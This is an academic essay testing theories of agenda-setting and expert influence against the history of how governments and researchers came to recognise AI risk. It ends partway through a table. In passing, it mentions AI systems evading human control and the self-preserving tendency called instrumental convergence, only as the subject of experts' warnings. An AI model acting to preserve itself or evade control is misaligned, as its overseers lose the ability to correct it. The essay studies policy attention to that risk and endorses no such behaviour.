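The political scientist Daniel Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, used the framework to study 63 strategic documents on AI that the US federal government published between 2016 and 2020. He coded more than 4,100 paragraphs for the events, indicators, problems and solutions they mentioned. Nearly 96 per cent of the 274 references to focusing events, and 84 per cent of the 294 references to indicators, fell into a category he called traditional, which included technical advances, adoption by industry and military competition. The most frequently mentioned problem was the need to realise AI's benefits. The much-publicised warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were "hardly present".

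The 96 per cent is a poor measure of how thoroughly the government ignored AI risk, because Schiff's traditional group includes "expert concerns" and a reference to Hawking's warning could have raised the figure. He wanted to compare economic and strategic aims with ethical ones, and he split AI risk among headings such as safety, misuse and value alignment. The documents barely mention Hawking or Musk, which is better evidence that the problem stream was not ready. But the documents come mostly from the executive branch, and Schiff coded them alone, so nobody knows how far a second reader would have agreed with him.

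Schiff draws two possible explanations from the framework for why broad statements about ethics seldom became specific policies. Some proposals, such as strict precautionary regulation, may have gone beyond what American policymakers would accept. Others may have seemed technically unworkable. He supports the second explanation with a report from August 2019 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards for American industry. It described broad agreement that standards should reflect ethical considerations, but doubt about whether the science was advanced enough to write them. Testing the policy stream requires documents like this, although this one concerned ethics in general and not loss of control.

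The study is less useful as a test of the framework itself. Schiff's competing predictions were about whether the documents would reflect an economic or a social approach to technology, and neither result would have counted against the framework. He also says that weak entrepreneurs, a failure to join the streams or the balance of political interests might explain what he found, though he rightly calls all these explanations preliminary. Together they cover every part of the framework, so almost any pattern in the documents would have fitted one of them.

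### From a government to a research field

Applying the framework to AI researchers means finding a counterpart for each concept. Herweg and colleagues faced a similar task when they extended it from democracies to autocracies. They checked its basic assumptions, then each stream, and derived new hypotheses that could turn out to be false. For instance, they expect people in an autocracy to raise a problem more readily if earlier government policy did not cause it, because officials may fear punishment for reporting the regime's own failures. A good translation adds testable claims like this one instead of only renaming the concepts.

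| Concept | In a government | In a research field |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers | Ministers and legislators | Conference chairs, journal editors, funders, heads of laboratories |
| Problem stream | Indicators, disasters, failed programmes | Test results, accidents, published failures of AI systems |
| Policy stream | A workable law or programme | A research question with a method and a way to check the answer |
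| Political stream | Parties, interest groups, national mood | Funders' priorities, professional societies, mood among researchers |
| Policy window | An election or a crisis | A change in funding or leadership, or a startling result |
| Policy entrepreneur | A campaigner, official or expert | A researcher or donor who promotes a new line of work |

The problem stream and the entrepreneur apply quite well to research fields, since test results have dates and a promoter leaves behind talks, papers and grants. The policy stream is testable only if the researcher decides beforehand whether difficulty should reduce attention or attract it, because otherwise difficulty could explain both neglect and interest. In Kingdon's account of the United States, an unworkable proposal usually failed to advance. In China, according to a 2008 study by Zhu that Cairney and Zahariadis discuss, a proposal that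 the bureaucracy could not handle routinely attracted attention from outside it, which helped to change established rules. Either effect might occur in research fields, since many scientists avoid questions they have no method for, but a famous unsolved problem can also draw people in.

In a research field, the streams are hard to separate because the same people fill several roles. Someone who finds a flaw in an AI system often proposes the remedy in the same paper, and may later sit on the committee that decides whether a conference should cover the subject. Robinson and Eller's study of Texas school policy, which Cairney and Zahariadis also discuss, found the same overlap between the people who raised problems and those who devised solutions. Herweg and colleagues answer a similar objection about autocracies by treating the independence of the streams as a "conceptual device", but if the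 streams need only flow as if they were independent, no observation could count against independence. A researcher should check whether the remedies existed before the problem attracted attention, and whether they came from people other than those who raised it.

The political stream is the hardest part of the framework to apply to researchers. An election has a date and a winner, and defeated politicians lose their jobs. Large AI conferences usually appoint new programme chairs every year, so if each appointment opened a window, a window would always be open and the concept would exclude nothing. Herweg and colleagues think a government is very likely to act on a problem that threatens its re-election. The closest equivalent for researchers is a threat to their funding, which could easily discourage them from agreeing that their own work is dangerous. The head of a professional society is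 a fair counterpart to the political sponsor, such as the president of the main American AI association who convened a panel on long-term AI futures in 2009, but this one match is not enough to make the whole stream applicable.

The framework also assumes that decision-makers have no settled preferences, which gives entrepreneurs room to persuade them. This is plausible for a minister with forty subjects to deal with, but much less so for AI researchers, many of whom hold firm views on what machines can do and what counts as a serious question. A study of a research field can still use the problem stream, the policy stream and the entrepreneur. But if its predictions fail, Kingdon's defenders could fairly blame the way the framework was adapted rather than the framework itself. The predictions at the end of this section therefore concern only governments.

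### Three windows that closed

A test of the framework needs policy windows that closed without changing the agenda, as well as those that changed it. Zahariadis included both kinds in a 1996 article on the privatisation of British Rail, comparing six windows between 1974 and 1992. For AI risk, three obvious candidates are the British debate over the Lighthill report in 1973, the computer Deep Blue's victory in 1997 and Bill Joy's essay in *Wired* in 2000.

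An event counts as a window if it made decision-makers or the public pay renewed attention to AI or to dangerous technology in general. Requiring attention to AI risk in particular would rule out, by definition, any window that closed without the risk being recognised. The coders should use only documents written within two years of the event, because people interviewed later know what happened next and may remember an opportunity that nobody noticed at the time. The judgements below are provisional because they rest on the best-known published documents, and unpublished papers could overturn them.

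**Lighthill, 1973.** The mathematician James Lighthill wrote a report for Britain's Science Research Council concluding that AI had fallen far short of its promises. He defended it in a televised debate against critics including the AI researchers Donald Michie and John McCarthy. The report gave a public funder feedback on work it had paid for, so a window for decisions about AI was plainly open. The missing condition was a suitable problem. Officials who accepted Lighthill's complaint that the machines did too little had no reason to worry that they would become too capable. Good had called for an association to study ultraintelligent machines only three years earlier, but his proposal addressed a question that the report had made look remote. This is the most secure of the three judgements, though minutes showing that a council member had raised loss of control would change it.

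In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Whether this was a focusing event depends on the definition. Schiff's codes include games, so he would count it. He contrasts his definition with a stricter one, in which focusing events are sudden, fairly uncommon and typically harmful, and the match harmed nobody. If it does count, the gap was probably in the policy stream. Vinge had argued four years earlier that nobody could reliably confine a superhuman machine, and he offered no safeguard that a legislature could have adopted. There also seems to have been no political sponsor, but confirming that would require searching the congressional and parliamentary records for 1997 to 1999.

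In an essay published in 2000, Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned about robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology together. He had an established reputation and access to the press, so he is a plausible policy entrepreneur. He also proposed that people give up research into the most dangerous technologies. This proposal would probably have failed the tests of feasibility and acceptability, because it required scientists and companies around the world to abandon promising work.

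Joy's essay also allows a comparison between nanotechnology and AI, because it warned of both dangers at the same time and with the same publicity. The nanotechnology danger got further in Congress, which in 2003 was already passing a law to fund nanotechnology research, so supporters of a study of self-replicating machines could add it to that bill. There was no comparable bill on AI. The nanotechnology law did require officials to consider, among other societal concerns, the use of nanotechnology to develop AI that exceeds human capacity. One clause in a law about something else falls well short of the threshold for recognition, and it may owe nothing to Joy. But it suggests that an idea gets further when Congress is already considering a suitable bill, as Kingdon's account of ready-made solutions would predict.

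In both 1997 and 2000, the missing element was most likely a workable proposal. This supports the framework only weakly, because plain disbelief would have left the same gap, since few people draft safeguards against a danger they consider imaginary. Private papers could show whether officials or scientists took the danger seriously, looked for something to do and gave up for lack of a practical measure. If they did, the missing proposal was a real obstacle, and not just a result of everyone thinking the idea too fanciful to act on.

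### Three written predictions

The list of windows must be short enough to leave some months out. American federal elections take place every two years, so a six-month window for each would cover a quarter of the calendar. Adding three months for every annual budget could raise that to half, and a few well-publicised AI incidents would fill most of the rest. The second prediction below therefore limits windows to a third of the months under study. A researcher should write down the list, and the rules for judging whether a proposal is "workable", before opening the records.

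1. **A workable proposal comes before lasting attention.** Take every national parliament that meets the three-year threshold for recognising AI risk. Papers from before the three years began will contain a problem that a decision-maker had named, a sponsor, and a proposal specific enough for an official to turn into a draft law, which at least two specialists outside the sponsor's circle thought feasible. One parliament that met the threshold without such a proposal would refute the prediction, provided the researcher had searched five years of its debates, committee papers and consultations. The proposal carries most of the weight here. A sponsor is almost guaranteed, since parliaments seldom hold hearings that no member wants.

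2. **First actions cluster in windows listed in advance.** Take twelve national parliaments and find the month in which each first held a hearing or debate mainly about AI risk. At least eight of those months will fall within six months after a change of government or a listed AI incident. If windows cover a third of the calendar and have no effect, the expected number is four, and eight or more would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time. Four or fewer would refute the prediction, because a result that low would be equally improbable if two-thirds of first actions really fell in windows. Five, six or seven would settle nothing. These percentages assume that parliaments act independently, which is doubtful when they copy each other and read about the same incidents, so the real evidence would be weaker. The researcher should also count changes of government separately, because a rival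 explanation based on what AI systems could do gives no reason for attention to rise after an election.

3. **The closed windows lacked a condition.** Two coders, working separately from documents written within two years of each event, will find at least one stream unready in 1973, 1997 and 2000. More specifically, they will find no official who saw loss of control as a problem in 1973, and no workable proposal in 1997 or 2000. If they find all three streams ready and an active entrepreneur in two of the three cases, the prediction fails. One such case would not be enough, since an open window only raises the chances of success. If the coders find a gap in every case but not the gaps named here, the core hypothesis survives and the provisional readings of 1973, 1997 and 2000 were wrong.

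## Turning the epistemic communities theory into predictions that can fail

Kingdon's framework requires a decision-maker to see some condition as a problem, but does not specify whose account of the problem the decision-maker believes. Haas's theory does, and it implies that governments passed over AI risk until a network of recognised experts shared a view of it and officials felt unsure enough to ask them.

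### The definition and the causal chain

Besides recognised expertise, Haas required an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Members may come from several disciplines, and the four things they share are, more exactly:

- values that give them a reason to act
- causal beliefs, meaning an account of what produces the problem and how different policies would affect it
- tests of validity, meaning agreed standards for weighing evidence in their field
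- a policy aim, meaning common work on the problem in the belief that people will be better off for it.

These elements separate epistemic communities from other groups. Economists as a whole are a profession, because they share methods but no common aim, whereas the followers of Keynes might be an epistemic community. An interest group has a common aim but no shared causal beliefs. Haas expected the members of an epistemic community, unlike those of an interest group, to withdraw from the policy debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs. By this definition, AI researchers as a whole are not an epistemic community, but a smaller network among them could be one, with the government as its audience.

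The causal chain begins with officials who are uncertain because they lack adequate information about their situation, or the general knowledge needed to judge what each course of action would do. It often takes a crisis to make them realise this, though the experts' own findings can also shock them into it. The experts then offer an interpretation that explains how some process works and what is likely to follow from acting or not acting. This is different from raw data or a guess about other governments' intentions. Finally, the interpretation changes policy, partly because experts narrow the choice by calling some options unworkable, and partly because some of them take posts from which they can defend the resulting policy.

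Each step by which experts influence policy should leave a record. For example, a minister who is unsure what a new AI model means asks for advice on a particular date, an adviser writes that developers cannot reliably check what goals a model has learned, and a later policy requires testing before release. Haas wanted to explain experts' influence, not the correctness of their advice, so a researcher can test the theory without settling whether the early warnings about AI were justified.

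### How the theory becomes circular

Suppose a researcher wants to explain why President Biden's October 2023 order listed the evasion of human control among the dangers of AI. The researcher finds several people who advised the White House and feared loss of control, calls them an epistemic community and concludes that they influenced the order. If the order had dealt only with discrimination, the same search could have turned up specialists in AI ethics, who also share values and aims. The search can hardly fail, because it starts from the policy and works back to whichever experts agreed with it. If a group must also have influence to count as an epistemic community, such communities are influential by definition, and no case can count against the theory.

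*The Epistemic Community Approach*, a 2000 article on monetary integration in Europe and East Asia, argued that researchers seldom justified their choice of community members, and that without a justification, finding a community whose beliefs affect the eventual policy "is always possible". The problem seems to have persisted. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, counted 638 works from 54 disciplines that cited Haas's introduction, but found that they rarely identified a community by its four shared elements and more often used the term as a metaphor for any group of experts who give advice.

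Even a careful definition of an epistemic community can include the influence that the theory is meant to predict. Cross (2015), in *The Limits of Epistemic Communities*, listed three signs that a group of experts is an epistemic community. Two of them, previous work together and a professional culture independent of the members' employer, can be checked beforehand. The other is that the group achieves more than its formal job requires, for instance by persuading others of new policies, so a test of influence should leave it out.

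### Choosing the members first

The remedy is to draw up the list of members before looking at what governments did:

1. Choose a cut-off date several years before the outcome, and use only documents from before it. For American policy in 2023, the end of 2017 would do.
2. Link any two people who wrote a paper together or spoke at the same small meetings at least twice. The largest connected group supplies the candidates.
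3. Have two coders read what the candidates published and record each of the four elements separately. The group qualifies only if, say, three-quarters of those with a stated view agree on each element.
4. Publish the list, and only then open the government records.

A researcher has to identify a community by its members' ties to one another before examining their beliefs. Selecting people because they fear loss of control guarantees that they share the fear, but doesn't show that they form a community. The researcher should also run the same procedure on rival groups, such as AI ethics researchers, to see whether they were equally cohesive but had less influence. This is practical for recent years because a co-authorship study of AI safety and AI ethics already exists. For the 1960s, when few people wrote about AI risk, the researcher would have to use letters and acknowledgements instead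 of joint papers as evidence of ties.

The label "AI safety" is a poor guide to who belongs to the epistemic community. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine the simple view that the field includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. They argue that people in the field often talk about it in ways that conflict with this view, so two coders could apply the label to quite different groups. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, thinks the community can't be defined precisely, because people belong by sharing concerns and not by joining anything. A rule based on ties will misclassify some people, but its errors won't depend on what governments later did, and the researcher can repeat the analysis with a stricter and a looser rule.

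Interviews record beliefs more directly. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with researchers, held between March 2023 and February 2024, about how an AI catastrophe might happen and what work would do most to prevent it. The interviewer asked participants to give their own views rather than defer to others, which helps separate real agreement from politeness towards famous colleagues. However, the questions changed gradually, so the answers are not strictly comparable, and they come too late to show what anyone believed before 2023.

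### Objections and replies

Officials may choose experts who already agree with them. Dunlop calls such a group a "governmental" community, which officials assemble to justify a decision they have already made. One of her examples is the Delors Committee, which worked on the plan for a European currency union. The political scientist Amy Verdun had treated the same committee as an epistemic community that mattered to the union's creation. Haas accepted that officials sometimes want experts as political cover or as someone to blame later, but replied that such experts may still push policy towards goals the officials had not intended.

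Haas's reply is reasonable, but it means the presence of advisers proves little. A study of the 2023 British AI summit would need to establish what Rishi Sunak's office wanted before it consulted anyone. If the plan stayed the same after the experts spoke, they supplied a justification and did not change the government's mind. Haas recommended asking which realistic alternatives the experts had closed off, a method Dunlop considers valuable and underused.

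Experts also disagree among themselves. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that the American community behind nuclear arms control was really several factions with common ground against their rivals. A community can therefore tolerate some internal dispute. Disagreement between communities is harder for the theory to explain. Dunlop describes how European and American experts interpreted the same evidence on growth hormones in cattle differently, and how governments used their advice to justify different policies. In AI, Yoshua Bengio has warned of losing control, while Yann LeCun, who shared the field's highest prize with him, has dismissed the fear. When recognised experts disagree, expertise alone can't explain which side officials believe.

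Finally, scholars have focused too much on successes. As Dunlop points out, Haas's cases show the greatest influence experts can have, which makes them a bad guide to what usually happens. In *Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making*, Löblová (2018) compared a success with a failure. Experts in both Poland and the Czech Republic campaigned for an official system of health technology assessment, which weighs a treatment's benefits, costs and wider effects, often to decide whether public funds should pay for it. The Polish experts trained ministry officials, gained influential positions in the ministry, convinced the minister and got their system, but the Czech experts did not get theirs.

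Löblová lists four explanations from the literature for such failures. The experts may not have reached or convinced the right people, rivals may have beaten them, some condition for success may have been missing, or decision-makers may have felt no need for advice. All four are sensible, but anyone who chooses among them afterwards can explain away every failure. To test the theory, researchers have to specify beforehand which explanation would apply and what evidence would show it.

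Cross revised the theory in 2013 to answer several of these criticisms. She asks how strong a community is, rather than whether one exists. Her main hypothesis is that more cohesive communities have more influence, and she measures cohesion by members' selection and training, the frequency and quality of their meetings, their professional norms and their common culture. In her version, members may work inside government and need not be scientists. Measuring cohesion makes part of the theory easier to test, because a researcher can compare the cohesion of two groups before knowing which prevailed.

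Another part of Cross's revision makes the theory harder to refute. Haas expected officials to look for new ideas after crises, whereas Cross thinks uncertainty is nearly constant and expects communities to be always at work. Influence in a quiet year would then fit the theory just as well as influence after a crisis. Cross may be right about how experts behave, but a test should use Haas's version for timing and hers for strength.

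### The four elements in 1965, 1985, 2005 and 2015

The table applies the definition to people who wrote about AI risk. Recognised expertise has its own row because a group can share all four elements and still have no standing with officials. "Recognised" has to mean university posts, prizes or editorships, because counting attention from officials as recognition would make the theory circular again.

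| Condition | 1965 | 1985 | 2005 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised expertise | A few individuals | A few individuals | Rare | Yes, for some members |
| Shared values | No network to share them | No network to share them | Yes | Yes |
| Shared causal beliefs | No | No | Mostly | Partly |
| Shared tests of validity | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Common policy aim | No | No | Research only | Research, but no agreed law |

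By 1965, Turing and Wiener were dead, and Good had not yet called for an association. Good and Wiener also gave different causal accounts. Good wrote about machines that design better machines, while Wiener wrote about machines that pursue badly chosen goals. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* links Wiener's essay to the outlook of today's AI safety researchers, but being their intellectual ancestor does not make him a member of a network.

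There was still no epistemic community for AI risk in 1985, although computer scientists had by then organised against another danger. In the early 1980s some of them founded Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which warned against trusting nuclear defence to software and came close to meeting Haas's definition. A general reluctance among computer scientists to get involved in politics therefore can't explain why no such group existed for AI risk.

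By 2005 a small network had formed around the Singularity Institute, several mailing lists and Bostrom's new Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Its members broadly agreed that a self-improving machine with the wrong goals could be disastrous, and they wanted research on how to prevent that. Few had standing in AI, and Rees had made his remark about the "visionary fringe" only two years earlier.

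The open letter of January 2015 brought in many established AI researchers, but the larger group agreed on less. People could sign a call for "robust and beneficial" AI without believing that loss of control was likely, and the letter asked for research, not legislation. Tests of validity were also unsettled. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem and may have lost some of academia's strengths by doing so. Haas required only that a community's members agree on its tests. But an official who cannot judge the arguments has to rely on signs such as university posts and refereed papers, so working outside academia could reduce the experts' influence even if their standards were high.

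These judgements rest on well-known published documents, and knowledge of the later history could easily have biased them. Coders should repeat the exercise using only documents dated no later than the year being judged. If the judgements hold, the absence of a full community is consistent with governments' neglect of AI risk before 2015. Like the missing proposals of 1997 and 2000, this is only weak support for the theory, because disbelief in the risk would have led to the same neglect.

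### A community without lasting influence

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, argued in 2024 that an "AI safety epistemic community" now exists. On their account it grew from the early 2000s out of overlapping groups interested in existential risk, in effective altruism (a movement devoted to doing the most good) and in longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the far future). They examined four sites where members recruit others and produce knowledge:

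- web forums and career advice, which draw people in and direct them towards jobs in the field
- forecasts of AI progress
- research papers on AI safety
- prize competitions.

These sites are useful for a test because a researcher could reconstruct the membership from their dated posts, papers and lists of winners. But Ahmed and colleagues define an epistemic community by its shared values and methods of producing knowledge, a looser standard than Haas's four elements. They also set out to explain how the community maintains itself, not whether it changed policy. They expect members' spread through companies, universities and policy organisations to guarantee them a continuing say in debates about AI. Members can have a say in those debates without influencing them, and Frazier judged in May 2024 that the community's early efforts, including an open letter calling for a pause in AI development,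 had fallen flat.

Kalish's thesis, *Existential Risk* (2025), directly examines the influence of AI safety advocates in the United States and China from 2015 to 2024. Kalish concludes that they had many attributes of an epistemic community but no lasting effect on policy in either country. In the United States, officials under President Biden were receptive at first, but political fragmentation and pressure for deregulation later prevailed. In China, the state supported principles of AI ethics and gave experts a role in its institutions, but put ideological conformity and national security first. Kalish argues that competition between great powers pushed the experts aside.

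Haas could accept this as a limit on the theory's scope, since he wrote that the international distribution of power still constrains what experts can achieve. But in Adler's study, the American arms control community helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting US and Soviet missile defences, despite an exceptionally dangerous rivalry between the two countries. Competition with China was already intense while Biden's officials were receptive, so its presence alone can't explain why the reception changed. The change of president fits the timing better.

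A narrower limit might work, in which rivalry blocks experts only when governments still doubt the danger itself. American and Soviet leaders both knew that nuclear weapons could destroy their own countries, so experts only had to persuade them that a particular treaty would help. This limit would add to the theory if someone stated it before examining new cases, but adding it only to explain AI would protect the theory from its clearest recent failure.

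Kalish's result is also weaker evidence about recognition than about policy. Congress held hearings on loss of control in 2023 and 2024, so the experts may have changed what legislators paid attention to without securing a lasting law. Dunlop argues that scholars should judge epistemic communities by what decision-makers learn from them, because their effect on policy is usually indirect. Even the result on policy was less clear by late 2026, when California's law was in force and three serious bills were before Congress. So far, the case is evidence against a strong version of the theory, in which a cohesive community is enough to change policy, but not against the claim that experts help put a problem on the agenda.

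### Experts as actors in Kingdon's problem stream

In *Who Is a Stream?*, Mukherjee and Howlett (2015) proposed combining the two theories by assigning a different group of people to each of Kingdon's streams, because they thought Kingdon had never made clear who drives them. Epistemic communities define problems. "Instrument constituencies" promote a favourite policy tool, such as emissions trading, whatever the problem. "Advocacy coalitions", alliances of politicians, lobbyists and others with common beliefs, fight to have particular problems and solutions adopted.

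Under this proposal, the two theories complement each other. Haas explains how a problem becomes credible, and Kingdon explains why a credible problem can still wait for a workable proposal and political support. Together they fit Kalish's findings, since we would expect an expert community without a lasting political coalition to win attention and then lose ground.

Mukherjee and Howlett's account fits Haas's definition less well. His communities share a policy aim and help to formulate policies, whereas Mukherjee and Howlett largely confine them to defining problems. The people who warn about AI risk also tend to propose the audits, tests and licences. Mukherjee and Howlett accept that epistemic communities and instrument constituencies can share members, and they leave the extent of the overlap to research. A list of members could measure it. If the campaigners for AI audits had earlier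 promoted audits for bias or financial fraud, they look like an instrument constituency. If nearly all of them came from the AI safety network, then one group was active in two streams, and the proposed division adds little in this case.

### Three written predictions

Each prediction uses a list of members that the researcher has published before opening any government records.

1. **Officials change their account of the problem after contact with the community.** Take the first policy document from each of ten governments that treats AI risk as a problem to act on. In at least seven, three things will hold: the explanation of how people could lose control will match one that listed members had already published, officials will have consulted a listed member beforehand, and the government's earlier papers will lack that explanation. Four or fewer would refute the prediction, and five or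 six would settle nothing. A minister who had already given the same explanation in a speech before any contact would count as a failure, because the experts would then have supplied support for an existing view.

2. **Countries with an active community act sooner.** Form twelve pairs of countries with similar amounts of AI research and similar incomes, where only one country in each pair had a cohesive group of listed members by the cut-off date. In at least ten pairs, that country will be the first to hold a parliamentary hearing mainly about AI risk. If communities have no effect, ten or more would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time. Six or fewer would refute the prediction, since a result that low would have less than a 1 per cent chance if the country with the community really went first five times in six. The pairs should leave out the United States and China, so that nobody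 can blame great-power rivalry for a failure.

3. **Members give up causal claims that the evidence contradicts.** Two coders from outside the field pick ten claims that members made before the cut-off date and that later AI systems contradicted. One candidate is the early expectation that a small team would write a program that then improved itself, whereas the most capable systems have come from companies that spend heavily on training large neural networks. Within three years of the contrary evidence, at least half of the members who made each claim will have publicly revised it, or stopped giving advice that depends on it. If most members repeat the same advice on the same grounds for more than five of the ten claims, the prediction fails. The group would then be an interest group by Haas's own standard, and his theory could not take credit for any influence it had.

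## Rival explanations and rules for weighing evidence

Kingdon's framework predicts that most governments will first act on AI risk within months of a widely reported AI incident, but so does any explanation in which politicians simply react to what AI systems do. A correct prediction supports a theory only if the result was less probable under its rivals, so a researcher has to state the rivals as carefully as the theories. The three rivals worth testing here are the capability account, the reasoned-dismissal account and the proportional-growth account.

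### Three simpler explanations

According to the capability account, attention to AI risk followed what AI systems could do. The early warnings concerned machines far more capable than any that existed, so people had little reason to act until such machines seemed close. Books, campaigns and elections may have shifted the date of recognition by a few years at most. The account's advantage is that it needs only one cause to explain why many AI researchers, the British government and the US Congress took up the subject within about ten years of one another, despite their very different leaders and habits.

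Some well-known converts describe their change of mind as a response to advances in AI capabilities. Fortune (2023) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had left Google to speak about the dangers, and quoted him as saying that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. Yoshua Bengio signed the open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause in developing the most powerful systems. Mila, the Montreal institute he founded, issued his *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, which cites an "unexpected acceleration" and adds that he probably would not have signed a year earlier. But Yann LeCun saw the same systems and, according to Fortune (2026), does not think that today's AI poses catastrophic risks. Capabilities therefore can't explain on their own what an expert concludes,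 though they may explain when experts change their minds.

"Capability" is also loosely defined. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and AI risk stayed off the agenda. A defender of the capability explanation can reasonably reply that chess is a narrow skill and that only general systems such as GPT-3 should count. But anyone who chooses that definition after looking at the attention data can make the capability explanation fit as easily as the policy-window one. The researcher should first publish a list of advances, using a rule such as "one system performs well on many tasks that nobody built it for", and set a time limit of perhaps two years for attention to rise.

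On the reasoned-dismissal account, experts knew the warnings and rejected them for stated reasons. The strongest version is that those reasons were good at the time, and that the experts changed their minds once the reasons stopped applying. Bengio gives an unusually detailed example in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He read a draft of *Human Compatible*, the 2019 book in which Stuart Russell warned about losing control of AI, and understood the argument. He set it aside because human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, existing systems were too incompetent to feel threatening, and it was hard to design safeguards for machines of an unknown kind. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two it had impressed him. His estimate for human-level AI fell to between 5 and 20 years,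 with 90 per cent confidence, and his old reasons no longer applied.

Bengio gives a less flattering explanation in the same essay. He writes that he was "somehow looking the other way", and that people brush aside the thought that their work may be destructive because the thought is painful. Even a good stated reason for rejecting a warning may therefore not be the reason someone rejected it.

There is also some evidence that many experts never knew the arguments well. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, and only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual term for the self-preserving tendency that Omohundro described in 2008. The experts who worried least were the least familiar with such concepts. These results are hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the reasoned-dismissal account, in which the sceptics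 have studied what they reject. They are compatible with a weaker form, because people can know an idea without knowing its label, and those already worried had more reason to learn the terms. The survey is also recent, so it is poor evidence about the people who led the field in 1975.

The null explanation, proportional growth, is that attention to AI risk grew only because attention to AI as a whole grew. Even a constant level of interest can produce what seems like decades of silence. Suppose one AI paper in 500 has always concerned AI risk. If the field publishes 250 papers a year, there is a 61 per cent chance that none of a given year's papers will concern it. If the field publishes 10,000, about 20 will, which is enough for a workshop. To a historian, this would look like a sudden rise in interest, although no researcher had become more worried. Proportional growth is also the easiest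 explanation to refute, because a lasting rise in the share of AI papers that concern risk would be enough.

### Which accounts can be true together

Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, points out that mutually exclusive explanations are "exceedingly rare" in social science, although most guidance on comparing explanations assumes them. The explanations for the late recognition of AI risk are typical in that they can overlap. The capability and reasoned-dismissal accounts are compatible when the stated reason for dismissing the risk was that machines were too weak, because better machines remove that reason. The accounts diverge when the reason was something else. A researcher who believed that machines can do only what people put into them had no obvious cause to reconsider when a program got better at translation.

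Advances in AI capabilities can also trigger the processes that Kingdon and Haas describe. A startling AI system might open a policy window, as in Kingdon's theory, or create the uncertainty that leads officials to consult experts, as in Haas's. In that case, the two theories add to the capabilities explanation only if the same advance had less effect in countries that lacked a workable proposal or an active expert network.

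The proportional-growth account is the least compatible with the others, because if the share of an audience's attention given to AI risk stayed flat, no window, network or new system raised it. The account could hold for newspapers but not for conferences, so the researcher should judge it separately for each audience. It is compatible with reasoned dismissal, though, since experts might have kept rejecting the warnings at a steady rate while the field grew.

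Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, suggest making overlapping explanations mutually exclusive by specifying how much each cause contributed. Their example concerns presidents who broke promises to protect domestic industry, perhaps to serve voters and perhaps to enrich themselves. They list five possibilities, from almost entirely one motive to almost entirely the other. A researcher could similarly compare "mainly capabilities", "mainly an expert network" and "both about equally". The researcher would need to define "mainly", and could do so by treating the main cause as the one whose absence would have changed the date of recognition by the most years. Nobody can observe that directly, but comparing countries gives some idea.

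Fairfield and Charman also insist that rival explanations be concrete. "The capability account is false" is too vague to use, because it could be false in many ways and nobody can estimate how probable a letter or a vote would be under all of them. If another rival turns up later, such as Bengio's suggestion that researchers avoided a painful thought, Fairfield and Charman would have the analyst add it to the list and start the comparison again.

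### Four tests and their arithmetic

Process tracing is the close study of evidence from within a single case to judge competing explanations of it. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, describes four tests, whose names go back to the political scientist Stephen Van Evera:

- **Straw in the wind.** The evidence slightly strengthens an account if it turns up and slightly weakens it if it does not. An example for the capability account is that newspaper articles on AI risk open with a recent AI system. Journalists like a fresh example whatever made them write the article, so this means little.
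- **Hoop.** An account has to pass to stay in contention, but passing proves little. For the reasoned-dismissal account, leading AI researchers of the 1970s and 1980s must have come across the warnings, because nobody can give reasons for rejecting an argument they have never met. But they could have met it and paid no attention.
- **Smoking gun.** Finding the evidence strongly supports an account, while failing to find it does little harm. For the multiple streams framework, this could be the minutes of a meeting at which officials accepted that the danger was real and dropped it because nobody had a workable measure. Few officials would write that down even if it were true.
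- **Doubly decisive.** The result strongly supports one account and undermines its rival. If the share of AI papers about AI risk rises after each listed advance, the capability account gains and the proportional-growth account is in serious trouble. If the share stays flat, the reverse is true.

Collier's table treats a failed hoop test as eliminating an account and a smoking gun as confirming it, though he warns against taking these categories rigidly. Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, withdrew similar wording of his own. Evidence may be lost or mismeasured, and an explanation that nobody has thought of may fit it better, so no single test can make an account certain or impossible. He prefers to ask how far each result should change a researcher's confidence, using a rule that goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes:

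posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how probable one account is compared with another before the researcher considers the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is under the first account divided by how probable it is under the second. The posterior odds are how probable the first account is compared with the second after the researcher has considered the evidence.

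For example, suppose a reader starts with even odds between the reasoned-dismissal account, in which experts knew the warnings and rejected them, and the capability account, in which they had no cause to think about them until machines improved. Suppose also that the chance of finding at least five of twenty AI textbooks from the 1980s that mention machines escaping control and give a reason for not worrying is 0.6 under the first account and 0.2 under the second. Finding them would multiply the odds by 0.6 divided by 0.2, or 3, making them 3 to 1 in favour of reasoned dismissal, a probability of 75 per cent. A reader who began at 1 to 4 would end at 3 to 4, or 43 per cent, and still think the capability account more likely. If fewer than five textbooks contain such a passage, the ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.8, so even odds fall to 1 to 2.

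The next table puts illustrative numbers on the four tests.

| Test | Accounts compared | Probability of the evidence under each | Ratio if found | Ratio if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Capability, proportional growth | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | Reasoned dismissal, capability | 0.95 and 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.10 |
| Smoking gun | Multiple streams, reasoned dismissal | 0.2 and 0.05 | 4 | 0.84 |
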